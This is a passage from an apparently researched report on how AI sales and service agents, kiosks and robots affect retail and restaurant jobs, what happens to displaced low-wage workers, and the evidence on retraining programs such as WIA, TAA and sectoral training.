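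Kitchen work is harder. Car parts are rigid and come in standard shapes, while buns squash, lettuce tears and cheese sticks to gloves. The robot would also have to work around hot oil and people in a narrow space, and somebody would have to keep it clean enough to handle food. If a restaurant made three items for each of 275 orders, a 96% success rate would leave 33 failures a day. An employee could correct many of them, but would have to stay close by. General-purpose robots can do useful physical work in controlled trials, but these results don't show that one could get through a lunch rush more cheaply than a person earning $15 an hour.

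### The limits of company reports

A chain's statement that it moved cashiers to other tasks may be true of everyone who worked there at the time, but it doesn't show whether the restaurant replaced the next person who quit or whether the reassigned cashiers kept all their hours. Chains also have a reason to emphasize reassignment. A columnist in Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot* warned that McDonald's could damage its reputation if customers thought it was using AI to eliminate jobs.

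When restaurants report higher efficiency, people can mistake savings from better management for savings from machines. Restaurant Business reports that Shake Shack's restaurants used to ask the whole crew to arrive at opening time, and that the chain now uses labor more efficiently. An investor who saw only the lower labor costs might attribute them to the kiosks.

Neither kind of report covers jobs lost at competing restaurants, even if a faster drive-through took their customers.

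Yum's restaurant software, Byte, combines ordering, sales and labor management on one platform, according to Kell. Yum therefore probably has the kind of staffing records that researchers lack for self-checkout.

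## Experiments with AI in selling and customer service

A drive-through customer has usually decided to buy something before speaking to anyone, but other sellers have to find possible buyers, answer questions, persuade, close the sale and deal with problems afterward. AI can now attempt all of these steps by text or telephone. The sales agent in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) can search a shop's catalog, check stock, put an item in the customer's cart and pass the conversation to a person. Developers can also build telephone agents from recordings of human agents' calls, as in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025).

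An experiment's implications for jobs depend on who would have handled the conversations without the software. It may take over conversations from workers, suggest replies for workers to use, or serve customers who would otherwise have had nobody to ask.

### Persuading people by phone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, ran an early test of software that sells by phone. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly scripted loan renewal offer from either software or a worker. When the software did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.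 The drop in purchases was smaller among customers who had used AI before.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder kind of persuasion, getting people to repay overdue loans. A Chinese online lender randomly chose some borrowers to receive calls from AI through the fifth day after a missed payment and from people after that. Other borrowers received calls only from people. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed over the next 11 months.

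Human callers also phoned more often, but that does not explain the whole difference. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower if the caller was an AI. Those who did promise an AI were also less likely to keep their word, perhaps because breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong.

The software took over calls from workers in both studies, and in the second it also left them with harder cases. After one upgrade, the AI collected 3 percentage points more in the first five days, but human callers then collected 3 points less on day six because the AI had already resolved the easier cases. The lender paid its callers partly by how much they collected, so better AI could lower their pay even if nobody lost a job.

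Debt collection differs from selling, and the lender's software dates from around 2021. Voice systems have improved greatly since then. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), job applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by people, and the workers hired were no less productive. Interviewing requires less persuasion than selling, but it still requires a long conversation that adapts to the answers. Companies have also begun to let AI handle entire customer service calls. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a registered trial, compares opening sentences for such calls, which go to a person only when necessary.

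### Answering shoppers' questions online

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested a chatbot at a large online retailer with customers in many countries. The main trial, in September and October 2023, included 44,614 shoppers who asked a question before buying. Some got the chatbot, and the rest got the retailer's usual automatic message that no service was available, because it kept its limited staff for problems after a sale. The chatbot therefore served shoppers who would otherwise have had no service, and the share who bought something rose from 6.0% to 7.3%.

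Further trials compared the chatbot with human agents and tried a combination in which people took over questions the chatbot could not resolve.

| Service tested | Compared with | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No service | +16.3% |
| Chatbot with human backup | No service | +25.0% |
| Chatbot | Human agents | +3.7%, not statistically significant |
| Chatbot with human backup | Human agents | +11.5%, weak statistical evidence |

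Given the margin of error, the chatbot may have sold anywhere from about 6% less to 14% more than human agents. The combination of the two had the highest estimated sales. It still needs staff, though presumably fewer than a service in which people answer every question.

In another of the retailer's trials, AI translated chats for agents in the Philippines, who otherwise replied in English. Customer satisfaction rose by 5.2%, according to the retailer's own analysis. The software also made it easier for the retailer to avoid hiring native speakers in each market, who would have cost about three times as much. Companies can therefore use AI translation to move service jobs abroad, even when it eliminates none. This is less of a concern for American agents who serve English speakers, because companies could already move their work to English-speaking countries.

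### The 2026 test against human sellers

Tannenbaum's sales agent, Javo, ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Eighty of them had no staffed live chat. The other 20, which included furniture shops, hotels and vacation rentals, already employed 59 people to sell by chat. During staffed hours, visitors to those 20 sites were randomly offered a chat with either Javo, which introduced itself as an AI, or the usual staff.

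| Among visitors who used the chat | Javo | Human sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bought, booked or became a qualified lead | 11.26% | 11.20% |
| Customer satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.06 | $3.40 |

The difference in cost matters more than the difference in sales. For every 1,000 conversations, human sellers would cost $3,400 and make 112 sales, while Javo would cost $60 and make 113. Even if Javo converted 5% fewer customers, the low end of the margin of error, it would lose between five and six sales. Each of those sales would have to bring in about $600 of profit to justify the extra cost of human sellers.

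These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company behind Javo, did not register the study and had no independent statistical review. Visitors also chose whether to start a chat, and a larger share did so with Javo than with people, so the two groups of customers may have differed.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chat agent, and by 16.9% compared with a general-purpose AI model in the same chat window. If both figures are right, the general-purpose model reduced revenue by about 6% compared with having no agent at all. Only about 8% of visitors sent it a message, so even if a bad chatbot drives buyers away, its effect on those visitors would have to be very large to produce that drop.

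If the comparison with human sellers holds up, telling customers about the AI no longer prevents most sales, as it did in 2019. Javo's customers opened the chat themselves instead of answering an unexpected call, and many had probably used other chatbots. Tannenbaum's test also compares the two options that companies increasingly face, since California and the European Union require AI to identify itself in some settings.

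### AI that advises support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who worked for a large software company. An AI assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

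The AI assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. With its help, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Some of the gains persisted when the software was down, which suggests that agents had learned from it.

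When agents used the assistant, customers were also more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. But if new agents become competent within weeks, a company loses less when an experienced agent leaves, which could make it harder for experienced agents to negotiate higher pay.

Ni, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). An assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions made service faster and improved customer ratings, with the largest benefits for weaker agents. The assistant did not reduce the share of customers who came back with the same problem. The best agents' ratings fell, and more of their customers had to contact customer service again. These agents, who handled several chats at once, spent more time away from each conversation when they used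 the assistant.

There is less evidence on AI assistance with selling. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 human sales agents, some of whom worked with a chatbot. The experiment found productivity gains, but with so few agents the result could depend heavily on the ability of individual agents.

### When AI takes the chat and staff supervise

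Alibaba has also tested AI that talks to customers directly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues report a trial with 647 service workers in August 2024. Workers in the treatment group supervised the AI on standard requests, took over if necessary, and still handled all other chats themselves.

The standard chats became 16.8% shorter on average, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The next table compares chats started by the AI with similar chats handled entirely by people.

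| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

When the AI finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they liked the service much less. When workers took over a chat, they had the most trouble with customers who were already upset. They sent these customers fewer messages and offered them fewer solutions than they did others, perhaps because they thought they could not save the conversation. Self-checkout attendants face a similar problem.

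The trial replaced little human work. Standard requests made up only about 6% of all chats, so the AI finished roughly 2% of the total by itself. Workers gave the other chats more attention, and their ratings rose slightly. Alibaba kept paying workers for standard chats that the AI completed, which another employer might not do. It extended the system to all its service workers the day after the trial ended. More capable AI could handle a much larger share of chats today.

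### Companies that rehired

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, relied heavily on an AI chatbot to cut customer service costs. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later acknowledged that this had gone too far, and Klarna began recruiting human representatives again in 2025, as Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company … wants you back*.

The Alibaba trial suggests how a company could make this mistake. A manager who looked only at chat length and repeat contacts would have thought the AI was doing well, because the damage appeared in customer ratings.

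TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that, in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure combines regret with rehiring and is not specific to customer service. A company that replaced 500 people and later hired 50 would count as having rehired, even though it had reversed only a tenth of its cuts.

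Managers who had refilled jobs told the staffing company Robert Half that the work needed human oversight or skills such as managing relationships. But these managers worked in fields like finance, law and health care, and Robert Half makes money by placing workers. Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common these reversals are, so Klarna's experience is weak evidence that customer service jobs will return, though it shows the risk of cutting jobs too quickly.

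### Why shop-floor selling is harder to automate

None of these experiments took place in a shop. A chat seller works entirely through text, so software can take over the whole conversation. A retail salesperson also has physical work, such as fetching another size and putting unsold items back.

Suppose a clothing shop has two salespeople on duty, each of whom spends 40% of the shift answering questions. If customers could get perfect answers from their phones, the shop would save 0.8 of a shift. The remaining 1.2 shifts of work would be too much for one person, so the shop would probably keep both. A store with ten salespeople could save four shifts.

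Trust may also protect some shop jobs. A customer may want advice from someone who can see how a coat fits, or may feel more committed to buying after a person has spent twenty minutes helping. Choi and colleagues' finding about promises makes the second effect plausible, but a borrower under pressure to repay is very different from a shopper. Customers were also about as satisfied with Javo as with human sellers, so trust in people may matter less than this suggests.

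AI can still reduce shop jobs by making online shopping easier. In Fang and colleagues' trials, sales rose most among people who had bought little from the retailer before. If some of them would otherwise have gone to a store, that store's salespeople lose customers even if the store itself automates nothing. Shop workers near new Amazon warehouses lost hours in much the same way.

### What one company's results leave out

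These experiments cannot show how much of the recent fall in American customer service jobs was due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure total employment or wages. Agents with and without the assistant worked for the same company, so a decision to hire fewer people would have affected both groups and not shown up in the comparison.

Agents who resolve 15% more issues per hour need 13% fewer hours to resolve the same number. The company could cut those hours, or customers might ask for help more often once help is quicker. If they asked 15% more often, the company would need as many hours as before. Companies also outsource much of this work, and many agents work overnight to cover American business hours. Some of the jobs lost could be abroad, and those losses would not appear in American job counts.

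Experiments on selling are also limited because the extra sales may come from competitors. Fang and colleagues found no sign that shoppers bought less elsewhere on the same site, but they could not see whether those shoppers bought less from other companies. The retailer might hire more warehouse workers while a rival lays off salespeople. If the rival then installs a similar chatbot, it may win back its customers without rehiring those salespeople.

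## What happens to service workers who lose their jobs

Job counts can show that a store cut a cashier's job, but not whether the cashier found other work. To learn that, researchers have to follow individual workers. They usually study displaced workers, who lost a job because their employer closed, moved, cut their position or lacked work. The term excludes people who quit for a better job or were fired for poor performance.

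### The government's survey of displaced workers

Every two years, the government asks a sample of households whether anyone aged 20 or over has been displaced from a job in the past three calendar years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 to 2025. Most of the detailed results cover the 3.3 million who had worked for their employer for at least three years.

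| Job lost, 2023–25 (three or more years with the employer) | People | Working in January 2026 | Unemployed | Out of the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail industry | 345,000 | 69.1% | 16.6% | 14.3% |
| Restaurants and bars | 126,000 | 54.8% | 8.1% | 37.1% |
| Sales occupations, all industries | 211,000 | 77.3% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| All jobs | 3,324,000 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

Retail workers did about as well as other displaced workers. Restaurant workers were much more likely to have left the labor force, but that figure is imprecise. The survey covers about 60,000 households, roughly one in 2,200, so the restaurant figure probably comes from about 60 people. Across all industries, 73% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had jobs again, compared with only 57% of those aged 55 to 64.

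Most people displaced from restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses had worked for their employer for less than three years. Subtracting those with three years or more from the total leaves 389,000 short-tenure workers. About 73% of them were working again, compared with 55% of the longer-tenure group. In wholesale and retail trade, short-tenure workers were less likely to be working again than longer-tenure workers, at about 63% compared with 72%.

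Of the long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs in wholesale and retail and found work again, about 13% had only part-time jobs. Among those who found full-time jobs and reported their pay, 55% earned at least as much as before, compared with 49% across all industries. But 35% earned at least a fifth less, compared with 27% across all industries.

### Comparing job losers with people who kept their jobs

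Comparing a worker's pay before and after a job loss can understate the lost earnings, because the worker might have received raises by staying. Suppose someone earned $6,000 a quarter before losing a job and earns $5,300 six years later. If similar workers who kept their jobs went from $6,000 to $6,800, the loss is $1,500 a quarter, not $700.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, made this kind of comparison with payroll records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986. Their basic equation is

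*y* = *a* + *g* + *b* × *x* + *d*ₖ + error,

where *y* is a worker's earnings in a given quarter, *a* is that worker's usual level of earnings, *g* is the general level of earnings in that quarter, and *x* stands for age and sex. The term *d*ₖ is the effect of being *k* quarters past a job loss, and it is zero for people who kept their jobs. The researchers let *k* start at −20, five years before the loss, because a struggling employer may cut hours or pay long before it cuts jobs.

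Researchers studied people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years. To avoid counting people who quit or performed badly, they focused on employers whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30%. Workers' earnings began to fall about three years before the job loss and stopped recovering after the third year following it. Six years after the job loss, earnings were still $1,500 a quarter below what the researchers would have expected, a loss equal to 25% of earlier earnings.

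Workers displaced from wholesale and retail trade were still losing about $6,500 a year in earnings five years later, as much as displaced car workers. Workers outside manufacturing earned 18% less than expected even when they found a new job in the same narrow industry.

Pennsylvania went through a severe recession in those years, and Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average loss would have been 30% smaller if the whole state had done as well as the Philadelphia area. On the other hand, they excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without wages, including some of the people who were hurt most.

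### Do low-paid workers lose less?

There are good reasons to expect smaller losses among cashiers and fast-food workers. Most have not spent years learning skills that only one employer values, or built up seniority that raises their pay. A cashier can learn another chain's register in days. The minimum wage also limits how far hourly pay can fall, and employers have hundreds of thousands of cashier openings every year. Many economists therefore assumed that losing a low-wage job did little lasting harm.

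In *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, Rose and Shem-Tov (2023) tested this assumption with about 233,000 full-time workers who earned $15 an hour or less in 2020 dollars. Retail salespeople and cooks were among the most common occupations. Half of the workers had worked for their employer for less than two years, so Rose and Shem-Tov could not use Jacobson and colleagues' method, which depends on long service.

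The researchers compared everyone at employers that suddenly shrank with everyone at similar employers that did not, in the same state, industry and quarter. The two groups had similar earnings before the cuts. The researchers could not simply compare people who left with people who stayed, because low-wage workers leave jobs for many reasons and those who left had already been earning 14% less.

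A complete shutdown made workers about 50 percentage points more likely to leave within a year. The increase was less than 100 points because many would have left anyway. Six years later, average earnings in the affected group were about $490 a quarter lower. If the whole difference came from the extra people who lost their jobs, they lost an average of about $980 a quarter each ($490 ÷ 0.5), or 13% of average earnings. Their total loss over the period was about $42,000 each, more than a year's pay.

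The calculation would overstate the cost of losing a job if people who stayed at a shrinking employer also lost pay, as Jacobson and colleagues found in Pennsylvania. Rose and Shem-Tov found that earnings fell in proportion to the share of workers who left, which suggests that this bias is small.

| Hourly pay before job loss | Loss of earnings after six years | Main reason | Did time with the employer matter? |
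|---|---|---|---|
| $15 or less | 13% | Less work | No evidence that it did |
| $15 to $30 | 17% | Lower hourly pay | Yes |

The minimum wage limited the fall in hourly pay, but it did not ensure that workers had enough work. Four to six years after losing a job, low-wage workers were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have one. They worked about three fewer weeks a year and three fewer hours a week, on averages that include those who did not work at all.

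A model that the researchers fitted to these results helps explain why recovery takes so long. In it, low-wage workers receive 0.29 job offers a month, or about one every three and a half months, so they can find a new job fairly easily. But nearly 95% of the offers pay less than $32,000 a year, and an offer above that level, which represents a full-time job at the upper end of low-wage work, arrives only about once every six years.

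The study left out part-time workers and anyone under 22 or over 50, so these estimates fit a 40-year-old who works full time at a department store better than a student with two shifts a week. Many of the workers studied were also looking for jobs during or after the 2008 financial crisis. But the method could also understate the harm from automation, because it measures what happens when one employer shrinks while others in the industry carry on as before. If every supermarket in a town installs self-checkout in the same year, a displaced cashier has fewer places to apply.

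### When the old occupation requires new skills

Technology can lower the earnings of displaced workers even if it did not cost them their jobs. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change in the worker's old occupation. They measured this change by the rise between 2007 and 2017 in the share of an occupation's online job ads that asked for computer or software skills. They matched this measure with the earnings of people in the government's displaced-worker survey.

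The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss* explains laid-off workers' losses by the way new technology raises the level of skill an occupation requires. For example, wholesale companies might start to require new sales representatives to use database software. A representative who never learned it may keep an existing job, because the employer and its customers are used to the old way of working. After a layoff, that person cannot meet the requirements for similar jobs and has to take a lower-paid one in another occupation. The paper's evidence fits this explanation, since the larger losses occurred among people who changed occupation.

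The 45% is an average for all displaced workers and probably does not apply to fast food. Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) lists food preparation and serving among the occupations where computer requirements rose least.

The 45% figure refers to losses from technology that makes workers more productive if they know how to use it, not from automation. Braxton (2020), in *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics*, distinguishes the two. Occupations that added computer requirements did not shrink as a share of employment, whereas self-checkout takes tasks away from cashiers without requiring much more skill from them.

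In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) linked patents to workers' records to study labor-saving technologies and technologies that assist workers. Labor-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all kinds of workers, while those that assist workers mainly predicted losses for older or highly paid ones. Cashiers are therefore more at risk from machines that do their job than from machines that make it more technical.

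### Where low-wage workers go next

Only about one in 20 people in low-paying jobs moved to a higher-paying one within a year, according to a study described in BenefitsPRO's *Stuck in a low-wage job* (2018). If everyone had the same 5% chance each year, 40% would move to a higher-paying job at least once in ten years. In practice the chances are unequal, so the same people may stay in low-paying jobs year after year.

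This is consistent with the government's finding that 55% of displaced trade workers with new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. That figure excludes everyone who found no full-time work, and a worker who moved from one $16-an-hour job to another counts toward the 55%.

Many of those who did move up went into sales jobs, such as selling insurance, financial products or goods to other businesses. Retail salespeople already have some of the skills these jobs require, because they have had more practice at persuading people than cashiers or fast-food workers have. The study covers low-wage workers in general, so it does not show how many came from each occupation. Moving into these jobs may also be getting harder, because much of this selling takes place by phone or online, where AI can now compete with people.

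Changing industries seems to help workers who choose to do so. *Are bad jobs dead ends or steppingstones to better things?*, from Harvard Kennedy School, describes research that followed thousands of retail and food service workers through the pandemic and the labor shortage after it. They generally did best when they changed jobs, especially if they moved to another sector, although staying sometimes brought faster wage growth. But people tend to move when they have found something better, so the same move might not help someone who has to take whatever is available.

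Displaced workers often have less choice. Jackson's *Job Displacement and Sectoral Mobility* (2021) found that losing a job made long-serving workers more likely to change sector than similar workers who kept theirs, and that education made it easier to change industry.

Some studies of career paths leave out workers who lose a job and are unemployed before finding another. Brookings' *Moving Up* (2021), for example, traced moves among 428 occupations using a government survey and résumés, but counted only moves without a period of unemployment. The routes it found out of low-wage work may therefore not be open to a cashier who has been out of work for four months.

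### Who could adapt to losing a job to AI

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimated how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. According to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, its index of "adaptive capacity" draws on workers' savings, their age, the density of the local labor market and how easily their skills transfer to other jobs.

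About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, and 26.5 million of them (71%) are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Exposed workers are therefore better prepared for job loss than average, partly because AI affects many well-paid office jobs. The other 10.6 million are in occupations with below-median capacity.

Retail and fast-food workers probably have little saved. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 30 hours a week would need almost $6,000 to replace three months' pay, before any unemployment benefits. Many fast-food workers are young, which helps because they have more time to train and are less likely to have a family to support. The local job market could matter even more. A salesperson in a large city may have dozens of stores and offices within reach, while one in a small town may have worked for the only department store.

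An occupation's average score hides these differences because it is the same for a 22-year-old cashier who lives with their parents and a 58-year-old cashier who pays rent alone. The index also uses workers' characteristics to predict how they would cope with losing a job, rather than tracking what happens to people who lose one. Like the AI exposure scores it relies on, the count of vulnerable workers can miss people whose jobs are threatened by self-checkout or kiosks.

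### People who were never hired

The displaced-worker survey records why a job ended but not whether a machine was involved. A cashier whose store installed self-checkout and one whose store lost customers to a website might both say their position was abolished. The survey also leaves out teenagers, who hold many fast-food jobs, and people who kept their jobs but lost hours.

The survey's largest omission is people who were never hired. If an employer cuts jobs by not replacing workers who leave for reasons other than displacement, the survey does not record those cuts. About 817,000 people reported being displaced from wholesale and retail jobs over the three years, or roughly 272,000 a year, while retailers alone recorded about 2.1 million departures in one recent quarter. The two sources count different things, but displacement seems to account for only about 3% of departures.

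Applicants who miss out on jobs are hard to identify. An 18-year-old who would have become a cashier in 2022 has no lost job to report and no earlier earnings to compare. Studies that follow laid-off workers therefore cannot measure this loss, however good their comparison group is.

Researchers can look for reduced hiring by comparing whole age groups. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of young workers fell more in occupations with high exposure to AI than in others. Payroll totals reflect reduced hiring, but they do not show what the young people who were not hired did instead.

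Some young people who would have taken these jobs may have found equally good ones, as many young women did after telephone companies stopped hiring operators. Others may have waited months for a first job or settled for fewer hours. To learn which outcome was more common, researchers would need to follow everyone who reached working age in places where stores and restaurants automated early, and compare them with people the same age in places that automated later.

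## Trials and records of retraining programs

Retraining is a common proposal for helping displaced workers, and the federal government has paid for it for decades. The earnings of people who finish a course are a poor guide to whether it helped, because many would have seen their earnings recover without it.

### Why earnings can rise after a useless course

Suppose a cashier usually earns $6,000 a quarter. The store cuts the cashier's hours and then the job, so earnings drop to $2,000 in the quarter before the cashier enrolls in a course. A year later the cashier has a new job that pays $5,500 a quarter. Earnings have almost tripled since enrollment, but the course may not be the reason, because a coworker who lost the same job and took no course may also be earning $5,500. Economists call the drop before enrollment the "Ashenfelter dip", after the economist Orley Ashenfelter.

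Displaced workers who sign up for retraining differ from those who don't. They may be more determined or have fewer problems at home, and this is even more likely of those who finish the course. Matching trainees with similar people who did not train may not remove these differences. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde showed that such statistical methods did not reproduce the results of a randomized trial, as Hyman (2018) recounts in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

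A randomized trial solves both problems because it assigns training places by lottery. On average, the applicants who win a place and those who don't had the same dip in earnings and were equally keen to train.

The lottery decides only who is offered a course. Some winners never enroll, and some losers find a course elsewhere. Suppose 60% of winners and 20% of losers train, and winners earn an average of $400 a year more than losers. If the offer helped only by getting more people into training, each additional trainee gained an average of $1,000 a year ($400 divided by 0.4, the difference in training rates). When winners and losers train at similar rates, even a useful course makes little difference between the two groups' average earnings.

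### The Workforce Investment Act trial

The main trial of federal job training covered programs funded under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA). From November 2011 to April 2013, the research company Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three levels of service. They also chose the areas at random, so the results apply to the programs nationwide.

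Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* gives the results after 30 months for three groups. The first could use only the basic services that job centers offer to everyone. The second could also get help from staff, such as skills assessments and one-on-one advice. The third could get all of this and apply for a WIA-funded course.

| Services available | Share who took any training |
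|---|---|
| Basic services | 34% |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% |
| Basic services, staff help and WIA-funded training | 50% |

Access to WIA-funded courses raised enrollment in training by only 9 percentage points, because many people without access paid for training themselves or found other funding. Only 31% of those with access took a WIA-funded course in the first 15 months. Others did not qualify or preferred to look for work, and some local offices ran out of money.

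Mathematica found no significant difference in earnings or employment between people with and without access to WIA-funded training, but called this evidence inconclusive. Enrollment in the two groups differed by only 9 percentage points, so even if a course raised a trainee's earnings by $3,000 a year, the group's average would rise by only $270, which would be hard to detect. The trial shows that adding WIA money for courses did little for job seekers as a group over 30 months, and that they lost some earnings while they studied, but it does not show that training is useless.

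Among people with access to Workforce Investment Act (WIA) funds who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found work in it.

Help from staff had clearer benefits. According to government payroll records, people who could get it earned about $3,300 (7%) more over three years than those limited to basic services. In the follow-up survey, the gain was about $7,100 (20%) over 30 months. The survey covers some jobs missing from the records, such as self-employment, but people may misremember their earnings or not respond. Even the lower figure is large, given that people who could get the help spent an average of only 27 more minutes with an adviser. They also attended more workshops, took more assessments and were more likely to earn a credential, so advice about which course to choose may have contributed.

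The trial began when unemployment was nearly 9%, and funding for the programs was at its lowest in more than a decade. Training might have helped more in a better job market.

### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition up to two years of paid training, and weekly income support after their unemployment benefits ran out. Everyone who qualified was entitled to this help, so researchers could not assign it by lottery.

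The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), matched participants in 26 states with other manufacturing workers who had claimed unemployment benefits in the same areas.

| Four years after losing a job | TAA participants | Matched workers |
|---|---|---|
| Had received training | 66% | 27% |
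| Average time in education and training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Had gained a credential or degree | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

Despite the extra training, participants earned about $3,300 less than the matched workers in the fourth year. Workers who spent two years in class had less time to gain experience in a new job. They also looked for work during a severe recession, while many of the matched workers had found jobs before it began.

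The comparison may also have been biased against the program, because a worker who expects to find a job quickly has little reason to sign up for two years of training. When Schochet and colleagues instead compared participants with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, TAA appeared to raise employment and have no effect on earnings by the end of the fourth year. They consider that estimate an upper bound, since the program may have led people to stay on benefits longer.

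Hyman got around this problem by using differences among Department of Labor investigators. Groups of laid-off workers had to petition the department for assistance, and it assigned each petition to an investigator, who decided whether foreign competition had caused the job losses. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, so two similar groups from the same industry could have different chances of getting help. Workers could not choose their investigator, which made the process much like a lottery.

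Hyman used government records on about 300,000 workers to estimate that trainees gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly advantage shrank over time, and by the tenth year trainees were earning no more than the other workers. The 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports the same results.

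The gains faded only in states where training was short, which Hyman takes as a sign that some of the skills became obsolete. The pattern also suggests that the training mattered more than the income support, though their effects are hard to separate because participants received both. Training cost about $10,000 a year and the additional benefits about $15,000 a year, so Hyman puts the annual return on the investment between zero and 9.1%.

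Hyman's study is better evidence of the program's effect than the official evaluation, because it relies less on finding comparable people and follows workers for longer. Its result applies most directly to workers whose petitions a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Neither study covers automation. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine would not have qualified for TAA, because foreign competition did not cause the job loss.

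### Sectoral training

The best results come from sectoral training, which prepares people for specific jobs in one industry. Local nonprofits usually run the programs. They work with employers to identify jobs that pay well and are hard to fill, screen applicants, teach both technical and workplace skills, and help graduates find and keep jobs.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) brings together four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants. The table shows how much more people who were offered a place earned than people who lost the lottery.

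| Program | Training | Second year | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three early programs, including Per Scholas | From 2 weeks to several months, in computing, health and manufacturing | +29% | None after year 2 |
| WorkAdvance (four providers, including Per Scholas) | From 2 to 32 weeks, in several industries | +14% | +12% in year 6 |
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mostly in computing and business | About +38% | +34% in year 5 |
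| Project QUEST | One to three years at community college, for health jobs | Slightly negative | +15% in year 11 |

Most Project QUEST participants were still studying in the second year, so they could not yet benefit from the training. Their earnings gain became clear in the fourth year and peaked at about 21% in the sixth.

The programs raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs. Employment rates rose too, but that effect faded in Year Up and WorkAdvance while the earnings gains lasted. In Year Up, the share of people working for at least $15 an hour after 18 months rose from 15% to 46%.

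Results from WorkAdvance's providers show how much the choice of job matters. Average earnings gains in the second and third years ranged from about $4,900 a year at Per Scholas in New York, which taught computing, to nothing at St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup. St. Nick's got more people into those industries, but the jobs there paid little more than the ones participants would otherwise have found.

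Among people who found work in the industry they had trained for, the most common job for Per Scholas participants was computer support specialist, which paid an average of about $49,000 a year. At Towards Employment in Ohio, which trained people for health care and manufacturing, the most common job was personal care aide, which paid an average of $13,000. A cashier who becomes a care aide may not earn more, although the occupation has more openings.

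#### Is it the training or the help finding a job?

The WIA trial found clear benefits from advice and none from access to funded courses, so the sectoral programs might work because of job placement rather than teaching. Two WorkAdvance providers inadvertently tested this. At first they tried to place half of their participants in jobs before training them, but they thought the results were poor and soon trained almost everyone first. People who entered after the change appear to have gained more, but the difference could be due to chance or to both providers' growing experience.

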